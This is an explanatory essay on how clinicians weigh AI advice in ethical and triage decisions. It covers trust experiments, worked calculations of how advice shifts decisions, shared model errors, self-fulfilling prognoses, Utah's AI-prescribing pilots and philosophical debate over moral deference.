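Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that people came to follow the AI more than the human expert, since the difference was significant for the last two decisions. They suggest that confidence grew because the AI made no obvious mistakes. But averaged over all four decisions, people followed the AI 54% of the time and the human expert 53%. The significance tests are also hard to reconcile with the percentages, because the six-point gap in the second decision was reported as not significant and the five-point gap in the fourth as highly significant. It seems safer to say that people followed the two about equally.

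These percentages overstate the influence of both advisors, because participants didn't answer before seeing the advice, and someone choosing at random would agree with it a third of the time. The researchers also made sure that none of the advice was clearly bad, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a recommendation that sacrificed lives for no good reason.

### Why do people follow advice they say they distrust?

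There is good evidence that people distrust moral advice from machines. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, with 2,604 participants in all. People trusted an AI moral advisor less than a human one, even when both gave the same advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human advisor.

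Participants especially distrusted advisors, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, which favors whatever produces the most good overall, even if it harms someone. They also expected more of it from an AI than from a human. Wolff's results fit with this. When ChatGPT's advice opposed people's first decision, they accepted it in 7.5% of cases if it was utilitarian and 24.5% if it asked them to be more generous. If clinicians react similarly, they may be more resistant to an AI that advises saving the most lives than to one that advises respecting a patient's wishes.

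People can trust an AI less than a human and still trust it enough to follow its advice. Most trust studies ask people to compare advisors, but someone facing a hard decision with one recommendation on the screen has no other advisor to consult. The Vienna doctors also gave some weight to software they rated low for trust.

People may also object to the idea of moral advice from an AI more than to the advice itself. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested this with 642 people and real dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. When people saw only the dilemma, they chose a human expert over an AI 72.6% of the time. When they could also read the columnist's advice beside GPT-4's, they chose the human 53.2% of the time if the advice was labelled and 46.3% if it was not.

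Some of the first drop may come from a change in the question. The researchers asked people who saw only the dilemma whom they would rather get advice from, but asked the others which piece of advice was more useful. People who saw labelled and unlabelled advice answered the same question, and comparing them suggests that knowing the source lowered preference for the AI's advice by about seven points. That is a small effect compared with the reluctance of people who saw only the dilemma.

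Many moral decisions also include a calculation. On the drone missions, someone could doubt the AI's integrity but still think it better at working out how many people each option would save. Similarly, a doctor who trusts triage software to estimate survival odds might also accept its recommendation about who deserves the bed.

For these reasons, a survey in which clinicians say they would never take moral advice from an AI is weak evidence that they wouldn't follow it.

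### Do shared values raise trust?

Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people trusted an AI's moral verdict more when it agreed with what they already believed, and that this agreement also affected their willingness to act on the verdict. If the same is true of clinicians, developers could make an AI more trusted by matching it to the user's values.

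In the Moment, a programme run by the US military's research agency DARPA, worked with medical staff to test AI systems matched to a person's own priorities in triage decisions that have no agreed right answer. The researchers measured how much each person favoured casualties who were not to blame for what had happened, or who came from the person's own unit. They also measured how people weighed their own safety, and whether they would leave a patient to look for more casualties. They then adjusted AI systems to make decisions with similar priorities.

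In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results for 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. When the staff had to hand decisions to either an AI matched to human priorities or an unadjusted one, they chose the matched AI 85% of the time. But an AI's similarity to a person correlated only weakly with that person's trust in it (about 0.22), accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

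These two results are compatible, because someone with only a slight preference can still pick the same AI every time in a forced choice. The medics also couldn't choose to keep the decision themselves, so the 85% doesn't mean they were happy to hand it over.

An AI's decisions aren't good just because they closely match what its user would do. A medic who would treat soldiers from his own unit first may trust an AI that does the same, even though this makes a more badly injured soldier from another unit wait.

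Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials at two military sites in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, Dstl's March 2026 announcement, describes the method but gives no results. Medics first worked through simulated mass casualties on a computer and in virtual reality. They then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities did or didn't match their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. The researchers told them only afterwards that it was an AI, so the trials can show whether people prefer to delegate to someone who shares their priorities, but not whether knowing that it is an AI puts them off.

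Park and colleagues found that people most often chose the advisor that shared their values but opposed their decision. The advisor that matched both received 31% of choices, and the one that matched only the decision received 29%.

One explanation is that people seeking advice want to hear the best case against their own view, in terms they care about. But the researchers inferred each person's decision from a questionnaire about general values and did not ask what they would do, so some people who chose the supposedly opposing advisor may already have agreed with it.

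There was no longer a clear favourite when Park and colleagues asked which advisor people would use for new tasks, such as screening job applicants or replying to a hostile comment. People refused all three advisors in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them, although the drafting question used different situations. People who held one of the competing values much more strongly than the other were more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

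Being willing to delegate to an AI is different from automation bias. A medic who hands triage to an AI after seeing it make sensible decisions may be acting reasonably, especially if there are more casualties than she can assess. She shows automation bias only if she then follows the AI's decisions despite accessible evidence that they are wrong, for example when a patient it has marked as stable is plainly struggling to breathe. A doctor who would never delegate a decision could still make that mistake with an AI that only gives advice. None of these studies tested whether medical staff would catch an AI's bad decision.

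Matching could make such errors more or less common. A medic might check an AI less carefully because it usually decides as she would, or she might notice more quickly when it departs from its usual pattern. Errors that the AI and the medic are both inclined to make would probably be the hardest to catch, because the AI's advice would confirm her first thought.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have given practising clinicians both sound and unsound ethical advice from an AI and recorded what they then decided. Some research examines only the AI's advice, such as the audit by Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. The experiment in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* had a medical setting, but its participants were lay people imagining they were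 medical experts, and the researchers warn that real experts may react differently. Such a trial looks feasible, since *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes a before-and-after test of AI advice with 50 American doctors, though that advice was clinical, not ethical.

Clinicians may defer less than the lay people in these experiments. They work under laws and professional rules, and many have made similar decisions before. People in Wolff's experiment who had already committed to an answer were less likely to change it, and an intensive care doctor with 20 years of experience may have settled views on many of the questions an AI could raise. She also has to explain her decision to the patient's family, while participants who chose to push a stranger in a hypothetical dilemma didn't have to justify that choice to anyone affected.

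Clinicians get much less feedback on moral advice than on factual advice. After enough false sepsis alarms, a doctor learns how far to trust the alarm, but she gets no such feedback on an AI's view of who should get the last bed.

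## How much does a recommendation change what happens to patients?

A recommendation moves a clinician's judgment by an amount that depends on the weight she gives it and on how far it is from what she already thought:

shift in judgment = weight on advice × (advice − first judgment)

The doctor with one free bed gave a weight of 0.3 to an estimate 20 points below her own, so she lowered her estimate for patient A by 6 points. The formula applies to moral judgments too, but any realistic calculation has to use weights from studies of factual advice.

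### Why a more accurate AI can mislead more

Suppose the doctor's first estimate is exactly right, so any move towards the AI's advice makes it less accurate. If the AI is off by 10 points and she gives its advice a weight of 0.6, her estimate ends up 6 points off. If a less accurate AI is off by 20 points and she gives its advice a weight of 0.2, her estimate ends up only 4 points off. The more accurate AI adds more error because its own error is half as large but she gives its advice three times the weight.

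This could easily happen in practice, since people check a system less closely when it has been reliable. It isn't a reason to buy the worse AI, because doctors' first estimates are often wrong, and a trusted AI then corrects more too. If an error is positive when an estimate is too high and negative when it is too low, the general rule is:

final error = (1 − weight) × doctor's error + weight × AI's error

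If A's true chance of survival is 50%, the doctor's estimate of 60% is 10 points too high and the AI's estimate of 40% is 10 points too low. If the doctor moves halfway to the AI's estimate, she reaches the correct figure, even though the AI's error was as large as hers.

### From a lower estimate to a lost bed

A shift in judgment affects the patient only if it changes a decision. The Vienna triage experiment allows a rough calculation of how often that happens.

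Suppose a doctor first puts a patient's chance of survival at 50.6%. In the statistical model that Laxar and colleagues fitted to the doctors' decisions, that rating corresponds to a 50% chance of admission to intensive care. Suppose also that the doctor is right, that the AI's estimate is 20 points too low, and that she gives the AI's estimate the median weight of 0.33.

1. Her rating shifts by 0.33 × (−20) = −6.6 points, to 44.0%.
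2. In the model, the odds of admission are 1 to 19 at a rating of 30.4% and 1 to 1 at 50.6%. They grow 19-fold over 20.2 points, or by a factor of about 1.157 per point.
3. Losing 6.6 points therefore divides the odds by 1.157^6.6, which is about 2.6.
4. The odds fall from 1 to about 0.38, and the chance of admission falls from 50% to 0.38 / 1.38, or about 28%.

The same bad estimate does much less to patients whose cases are clearer.

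| Doctor's first survival rating | Chance of admission without the advice | Chance of admission after advice 20 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 30.4% | 5% | 2% |
| 50.6% | 50% | 28% |
| 70.8% | 95% | 88% |

The effect also depends heavily on how the doctor responds. The borderline patient's chance stays at 50% if the doctor ignores the AI, but falls to 19% if she moves halfway toward its recommendation. Both responses were common in Vienna.

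The 28% is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the link between ratings and admissions is a correlation. A patient's age may lower both the rating and the doctor's willingness to admit, and a doctor who has already decided may choose a rating to fit. In either case, lowering the rating would reduce the patient's chance of admission by less than calculated. The effect could also be larger, if a pessimistic estimate makes a doctor less willing to admit the patient even when she keeps her own rating. Laxar and colleagues also cite research showing that the weight people give to advice varies with how far it is from their first judgment, so 0.33 may be wrong for a gap of 20 points.

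### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose clinicians working alone decide whether to continue treatment in 1,000 cases, and 80% of their decisions are right by some stated standard, such as the patient's known wishes. The AI is right in 90% of cases, and its errors are independent of theirs. Its advice could then correct 180 of the clinicians' 200 wrong decisions, but it could also turn 80 of their 800 right decisions into wrong ones.

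net gain = (rate of right switching × 180) − (rate of wrong switching × 80)

If the clinicians can't tell good advice from bad and switch half the time when they disagree with the AI, they correct 90 errors and introduce 40 per 1,000 cases, which raises their accuracy from 80% to 85%. The AI would do harm on balance only if they were more than 2.25 times as likely to follow its wrong advice as its right advice. Küper's dermatologists made about 10% of the possible right switches and 14% of the possible wrong ones. At the accuracy levels assumed here, those rates would still produce a net gain of about 7 cases in 1,000.

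Real errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 60 of the AI's 100 errors, instead of 20, fall on cases that the clinicians also get wrong. The AI could then correct 140 wrong decisions and make 40 right ones wrong. If clinicians switched to its answer in half of these cases, the net gain would still be 50 correct decisions. But the clinician and the AI would now agree on the wrong answer in 60 cases, and the AI's recommendation would give the clinician no reason to reconsider.

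### Who bears the losses

A net gain can hide a loss for one group of patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have a severe disability. The AI is right about only half of them because it learned from records in which doctors underestimated such patients. It is right about 850 of the other 900, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. The clinicians are right about 80% of each group and again switch half the time.

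| | Right without AI | Corrected | Spoiled | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 other patients | 720 | 85 | 20 | 785 |
| 100 disabled patients | 80 | 5 | 20 | 65 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 40 | 850 |

The totals are the same as before, and a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would consider the AI a success. Clinicians could limit the damage by trusting the AI less for disabled patients, but only if they knew it performed worse for those patients. In the crisis hotline experiment, clinicians followed racially biased instructions about as readily as unbiased ones.

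Subtracting spoiled cases from corrected ones also assumes that they matter equally. The panel behind *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* (status epilepticus is a dangerously prolonged seizure) considered some errors far worse than others. It agreed that most patients and families would much rather endure a long period of uncertainty than have a wrong prediction lead to the death of someone who might have recovered reasonably well.

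Suppose every spoiled case is a death of that kind, and every corrected case spares a patient futile treatment. If one such death is as bad as futile treatment for three patients, the 40 spoiled cases are as bad as 120 cases of futile treatment and outweigh the 90 corrected ones. The panel didn't quantify the difference, and it recognised that people's values vary greatly.

### One error in many hospitals

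Doctors make different mistakes, some of which cancel out across many doctors, but a shared AI's errors don't cancel because they push every doctor's estimate in the same direction. If one model underestimates the survival of patients over 80 by 20 points, and doctors everywhere give its estimate a weight of 0.33, their average estimate for those patients drops by 6.6 points in every hospital that uses the model. Based on the Vienna figures, about 220 fewer out of 1,000 borderline patients would be admitted. Where beds are scarce, other patients would get those places, so the harm would come from which patients are turned away.

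Predictive AI is common enough for this to matter. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 71% of American hospitals reported in 2024 that they used predictive AI in their record systems, though that figure doesn't show how many share a model.

Sharing a model also makes a second opinion less useful. If two hospitals each wrongly refuse 10% of suitable patients, and their errors are independent, only 1% of suitable patients will be refused by both. If both hospitals follow the same AI, and it also wrongly refuses 10%, the figure is 10%. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports an argument by Creel and Hellman that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even if the system is accurate overall.

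Buying different models may help less than hoped. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

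Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Both comparisons probably exaggerate the problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often one expects independent models to agree. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so even unrelated models would agree more than a third of the time. Some of the applicants whom every model rejected may also have been unqualified.

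A shared model can sometimes be the better choice. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them on its own. But in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find that the informational case for using several algorithms holds only if the single one is no better than the alternatives. Both papers are mainly about decisions such as hiring, where employers compete for the same people. In medicine, the benefits of a clearly better single model might outweigh the harm from its shared errors, and a developer could correct a shared error everywhere at once.

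### Questions the software never raises

An AI can also affect patients by leaving something out. The formula for the shift in judgment can't measure this effect, because there is no advice to compare with the doctor's first judgment.

*Medical futility and its challenges* points out that survival scores, for example, contain no information about a patient's life after intensive care or about what the patient and family want. The review also notes that a 1% chance can seem much better to them than no chance. A doctor who would normally have asked the family about their wishes might go straight to a decision after seeing a score, which would be a moral version of an omission error.

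A doctor could give the AI's estimate no weight and still spend her time on survival when the patient's wishes should have settled the matter. The Vienna experiment couldn't have detected this effect, because every doctor rated survival first and none worked without the AI.

### Gloomy predictions that come true

To count corrected and spoiled cases, someone must eventually find out who was right. That may be impossible if doctors act on a prediction of death by ending treatment. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes* describes a hypothetical patient, Hans, aged 62, in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery, and they and his family decide to withdraw life support. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will ever know.

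*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes two ways a prediction that a patient will die can fulfil itself. It can change only how the death comes about, if the patient would have died anyway, or it can lead to the death of a patient who would have recovered. A hospital's records would look the same in both cases.

Checking a model's accuracy after a hospital starts using it may not reveal that it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they have a better prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond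 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help.

Some invented numbers show how this can look like success. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The new policy leads to 20 more deaths within six months for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, yet it raises measured accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

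In this example, the hospital could notice that only 30% of the patients survived when the model had predicted 50%. But a mismatch doesn't prove harm. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors then treat them effectively, fewer of them will have heart attacks than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted percentages match what happens both before and after a hospital adopts it, the model has not changed any treatment that affects outcomes.

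Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one and now follow the model's cut-off exactly. If doctors followed the cut-off for only half of the patients with fast-growing tumours, there would be half as many extra deaths.

It is uncertain how often doctors' own pessimistic predictions cause avoidable deaths. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review the cases of 1,431 patients treated at one American centre. The patients had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

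In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did. But 1% is a low threshold, and all the experts put the chance at 5% or more in only 70 cases, about one in twenty. They knew these patients had died, though, which may have made them more pessimistic.

A better test is to follow patients whose doctors kept treating them. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had no more than a moderate disability.

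A single warning sign was sometimes misleading. Of the 29 patients who were tested in the first week and later recovered well, 5 had lost certain eye reflexes, which doctors take as a sign of severe brain damage. But nobody who recovered well had two or more such signs within 14 days. This is reassuring about careful human prognosis, although with so few recoveries, the true rate of false alarms from two or more signs could be several percent.

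*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review, mentions documented cases in which doctors delayed withdrawing treatment to allow organ donation, and the patient survived and recovered well.

An AI trained on hospital records could reinforce human pessimism about who will survive. If it treats every death after treatment was withdrawn as unavoidable, it will predict death for similar patients. Doctors who give its predictions some weight will then withdraw treatment more often, and the next version will learn from those deaths too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this might affect people who have had a stem-cell transplant. A hospital might reserve ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. If a model predicts a lower chance for transplant patients,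 they never get ECMO, and their survival may get worse as a result. Improvements in ECMO could later make it worthwhile for them, but the hospital would have no new cases to learn that from.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake by withholding a treatment because a patient's predicted risk looks low. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models learn from data in which some patients had already received the treatment in question. A low predicted risk may then mean only that the treatment worked.

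### Does the effect depend mostly on how people weigh the advice?

The amount an AI's ethical advice shifts a person's judgment equals the weight the person gives the advice multiplied by the gap between the advice and their first judgment. Doubling either one doubles the shift, so neither matters more in general.

The difference between two patients can depend more on how far the AI's advice is from the doctor's first judgment or on how much weight the doctor gives it, whichever varies more. Typical weights in the Vienna and palliative care experiments ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, a ratio of about 1.4. If one model's advice was 5 points from the doctor's first judgment and another's was 20, that fourfold difference would make the choice of model matter more. But if one doctor ignored the AI and another moved halfway towards its advice, the choice of doctor would matter more, however different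 the models were.

The content of a recommendation also determines which way a doctor's judgment moves, while the weight the doctor gives it, between 0 and 1, affects only how far. If a hospital persuaded its doctors to trust an AI twice as much, the AI's good and bad advice would both have roughly twice as much influence.

### Advice that bypasses the clinician

When patients consult an AI directly, the effect of its advice doesn't depend on how much weight a clinician gives it. A patient who asks a chatbot whether to stop chemotherapy decides for herself how much to trust the answer, and her doctor may hear only her decision. Many people consult medical chatbots. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that one company, Doctronic, claims to have handled more than 14 million chats.

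AI can also affect patients less obviously, through scheduling, which was among the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI in American hospitals in 2024. When there are too few appointments, deciding who gets the next one is a question of fairness, and software may assign it without a clinician ever reviewing the decision.

Utah is testing how far an AI can prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot there in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults based on a questionnaire and facial photographs. The pilot runs for 12 months and is not a state endorsement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages.

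| Stage | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

By the third stage, most prescriptions take effect as the AI wrote them unless the patient declines, so the AI's recommendation has a weight of 1. If 2% of these prescriptions were wrong, the monthly sample would include only about a tenth of the errors, and the patients might already be using the medicine.

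To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's approval, no serious adverse events and 95% agreement between the AI and physicians. The agreement rate may be inflated, because physicians in the first stage review a prescription the AI has already written. If they defer to it, as other clinicians have deferred to AI advice, their agreement will partly reflect its influence on them.

The risks of the acne pilot are small. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it refers patients who need anything else to the company's clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, covers 192 drugs, including some for anxiety and depression. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians in that pilot review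 the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs before the AI takes over.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of design in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), citing medical scholarship that warns that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. Renewing an antidepressant can also take more judgment than treating acne, since a patient may have good reasons to stop that never come up in a chat about refills.

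## Is it wrong for a clinician to defer on a moral question, and who is responsible?

A doctor defers when she accepts an AI's survival estimate, and also when she accepts its advice to override a patient's refusal. Many philosophers see nothing wrong with the first but are uneasy about the second. They call it moral deference, which means accepting a moral conclusion because another person or an AI gave it, without understanding the reasons for it. A doctor who takes advice and thinks it through is not deferring in this sense.

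Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, describe a case based on one author's experience as a hospital ethicist. A 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth was in hospital for something minor and began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. He understood his illness well. The nurses were distressed by the thought of either letting him stop or forcing the drugs on him. Suppose they had asked an AI, it had answered "respect his refusal", and they had done so only because of that answer.

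### For and against moral deference

The best-known case against moral deference is Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). According to Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Hills holds that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts, though there are probably exceptions. Her argument depends on moral understanding, which her *Moral Testimony* (2013) describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and work out from the reasons what to do, both in that case and in similar ones.

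The ethicist helped the nurses develop this kind of understanding. Forcing a life-saving drug on a patient can be right when one dose is enough, but this patient would have needed it twice a day, indefinitely, and the long-term benefit depended on his cooperation. Unlike a nurse who has only the AI's verdict, a nurse who understands this can explain the decision to his family and will think again if the next patient needs only a single injection.

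Hills also thinks that an action done out of deference lacks moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, and the same would be true of the nurses.

Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) asks why deferring to someone else on a moral question seems odd. If some people know more about morality than others, asking them should be as sensible as asking a cardiologist about a heart. *Are there moral experts?*, a podcast episode with McGrath, observes that clinicians who request ethics guidance treat it much as they would a cardiologist's advice.

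Knutzen lists McGrath's paper among those that explain why moral deference seems odd by pointing to limits on what people can know. For example, moral experts are hard to identify, and people disagree a lot about moral questions. This explanation fits medical AI well, since a hospital can't check moral advice against outcomes the way it can check survival estimates. Hills replies that this can't be the whole explanation, because a person who doubts everyone's moral reliability should doubt her own too. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests instead that moral deference seems odd for the same reason that deferring to an equal does. If so, the oddity would be no objection to following an AI whose moral judgment was clearly better than its user's.

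Enoch (2014) argues in *A Defense Of Moral Deference* that deferring can be a duty. He summarises the argument in *Moral Deference*, starting from the claim that people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If an adviser is more likely to be right, deferring lowers that risk. Suppose the nurses would be right in 80% of such cases and the AI in 90%. The nurses would then double the patient's risk of being wronged, from 10% to 20%, if they insisted on their own judgment.

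Enoch accepts that moral deference still seems fishy, and he attributes this to the emotions that go with moral judgment. A good nurse is troubled by the thought of holding down a frightened teenager, not just by the abstract thought of doing something wrong. A nurse who only defers may be troubled only by the abstract thought. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about any opaque evidence in moral matters, which would include advice from an AI whose workings nobody can follow.

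Enoch's argument is stronger for clinicians than for people deciding about their own lives, because a clinician's mistake can harm the patient. The 17-year-old has a greater stake in getting the right treatment than in the moral worth of the nurses' reasons. But Hills's point about understanding still matters to patients, since a nurse who doesn't know why the last decision was right may get the next one wrong.

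Hills also allows people to defer when their own judgment is too biased or flawed to rely on. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, so he should sometimes take women's word for it. A doctor who knows she tends to undervalue the lives of disabled patients may be in Peter's position, though an AI would help her only if it hadn't learned the same prejudice.

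The 90% figure is the weak point in Enoch's argument when it is applied to AI. METHAD's 75% agreement with human verdicts on new cases measures how well it imitates ethicists, and doesn't show that it makes better moral decisions than nurses. Until someone shows that an AI is more reliable by a standard clinicians accept, the duty to reduce risk doesn't require them to defer to it.

Knutzen takes a middle position that suits hospitals. On this view, deferring once is often fine when a decision can't wait, but it is disappointing if someone still holds a moral belief 20 years later only because a teacher told him it was true. Nobody would mind if he had learned facts about arctic foxes that way. A night nurse could therefore follow the AI at 3 a.m. and think the case through later. Knutzen also grants that moral reflection takes time people could spend on other important things, which matters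 on a busy ward. *Deference or critical engagement* goes further and argues that healthcare staff should treat ethics guidance as advice that informs their own reflection, not as the answer.

### Following a machine against the evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people can't check in a reasonable time. They object to strong automation bias, in which someone pays attention to contrary evidence and still follows the system.

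They imagine an experienced radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that it has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has a long history of smoking, both well-known warning signs. She judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient without follow-up because she thinks the software is more likely to be right. On a common view of autonomy, people govern themselves only if their actions fit their beliefs, so she is not governing herself when she discharges the patient.

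The inconsistency disappears if the software has a better record. Suppose it is right in 70% of the cases where it and the radiologist disagree. She can then believe that the nodule looks bad but is probably benign. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover people who are unsure of themselves and trust the system more. The radiologist should still not discharge the patient, but now the reason is simply that a 30% chance of cancer easily justifies another scan.

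They offer two further arguments about autonomy. The first is that a person must be able to revise her beliefs, and if she keeps trusting a system however many errors it makes, she may not be exercising that ability. The second is that clinicians may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide if their hospital demands a long justification for overriding the AI but none for agreeing with it, and if they also lose practice at deciding. Both arguments plausibly describe what could go wrong over the years, but neither shows that it is wrong to follow a usually reliable system on one occasion.

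A system's overall record can also hide poor performance for one group. In the invented hospital whose AI did worse for disabled patients, the AI was right in 81% of its disagreements with clinicians about other patients, but in 20% of those about disabled patients. A clinician who defers because the AI is usually right has a good reason to do so for other patients, but would usually be making a mistake if the patient were disabled. Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar point with a loan officer who trusts an AI's assessment of a gig worker despite knowing that its data include few gig workers.

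*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account of when to defer. On this kind of view, a clinician treats the AI's output as one piece of evidence and weighs it with everything else she knows. The radiologist could give the software's assessment a lot of weight if it had a good record on similar nodules, while still taking the spiky edges into account.

The last argument by Jovchevski and colleagues, about duty, comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics say that a human must decide whether to kill because a machine can't appreciate the worth of a life. If a hospital keeps a clinician involved in life-and-death decisions for the same reason, she must be able to justify her decisions by the facts of the case, not just by the system's general reliability. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that a harmful error by a clinician who defers because the system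 is generally reliable is morally worse than the same error by a machine with explicit authority to decide.

That suggestion is hard to accept from the patient's side, since the harm is the same. On a factual question, the AI's record in similar cases is a good reason to follow its advice, and a patient harmed because a doctor trusted her own weaker judgment could complain just as much. The argument from duty is much more convincing on moral questions, because a family that asks why the team stopped treatment deserves a reason, and the AI's record isn't one.

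### Can an AI ethics adviser have authority?

Byrnes and Robinson doubt that an AI could provide such a reason either. They mainly discuss systems like METHAD, which learn from ethicists' verdicts. Such a program might report, perhaps with numbers, that autonomy outweighed the health benefit in the 17-year-old's case. They compare this to explaining a football result by saying that the winners scored more points. The nurses would still not know why autonomy mattered more here than in other cases.

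A hospital could ask a language model to write the missing explanation, but Byrnes and Robinson say this would only be a rationalisation. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean so that he can play golf, then searches online for reasons doctors commonly give, which may be respectable but were not why he recommended it.

This is a good objection if the nurses want to know how the first program reached its verdict. But they mainly need to know whether the verdict is right, and a sound argument can show them that no matter who wrote it. If they read in a language model's argument that someone would have to force the drugs on the patient twice a day, they could see for themselves why that matters. On Hills's account, they would then no longer be deferring. But a fluent argument for a bad recommendation might convince them too.

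Byrnes and Robinson also present a dilemma about how much authority to give the AI. If staff are free to ignore it, they will follow it only when they already agree, so there is little point in asking. If they must follow it, nobody can stop its mistakes, including those caused by a typing error when someone enters the case. A hospital could have a human ethicist check every recommendation, but then it would lose the savings that made the AI attractive.

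The first half of the dilemma seems to overlook some possibilities. In advice experiments, people often move partway towards advice they disagree with. An evenly split team could reasonably let a reliable recommendation decide the matter, and it might notice something it had missed even when it rejects the advice.

Staff can ignore human ethicists too, but Byrnes and Robinson reply that an ethicist gives reasons, responds to objections, and learns details of the case that don't fit into a form. A chatbot can now do some of this in conversation, so it differs less from an ethicist than METHAD did. But it still depends on what the staff choose to tell it, whereas an ethicist can talk to the patient.

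### When the patient's wishes are known

Who has the better moral judgment matters much less when the patient can decide. If patient B has signed a refusal of intensive care, that decision is his to make. Competent adults can generally refuse treatment for reasons that their doctor, or an AI, considers foolish. A doctor who respects B's refusal isn't showing moral deference in Hills's sense, because she understands the reason to respect it, which is that it is his body and his life.

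An AI could still help B with the facts, such as how likely he is to leave hospital alive. Neither the AI's opinion nor the doctor's about how he ought to weigh those facts should count for much, however reliable either is about other moral questions.

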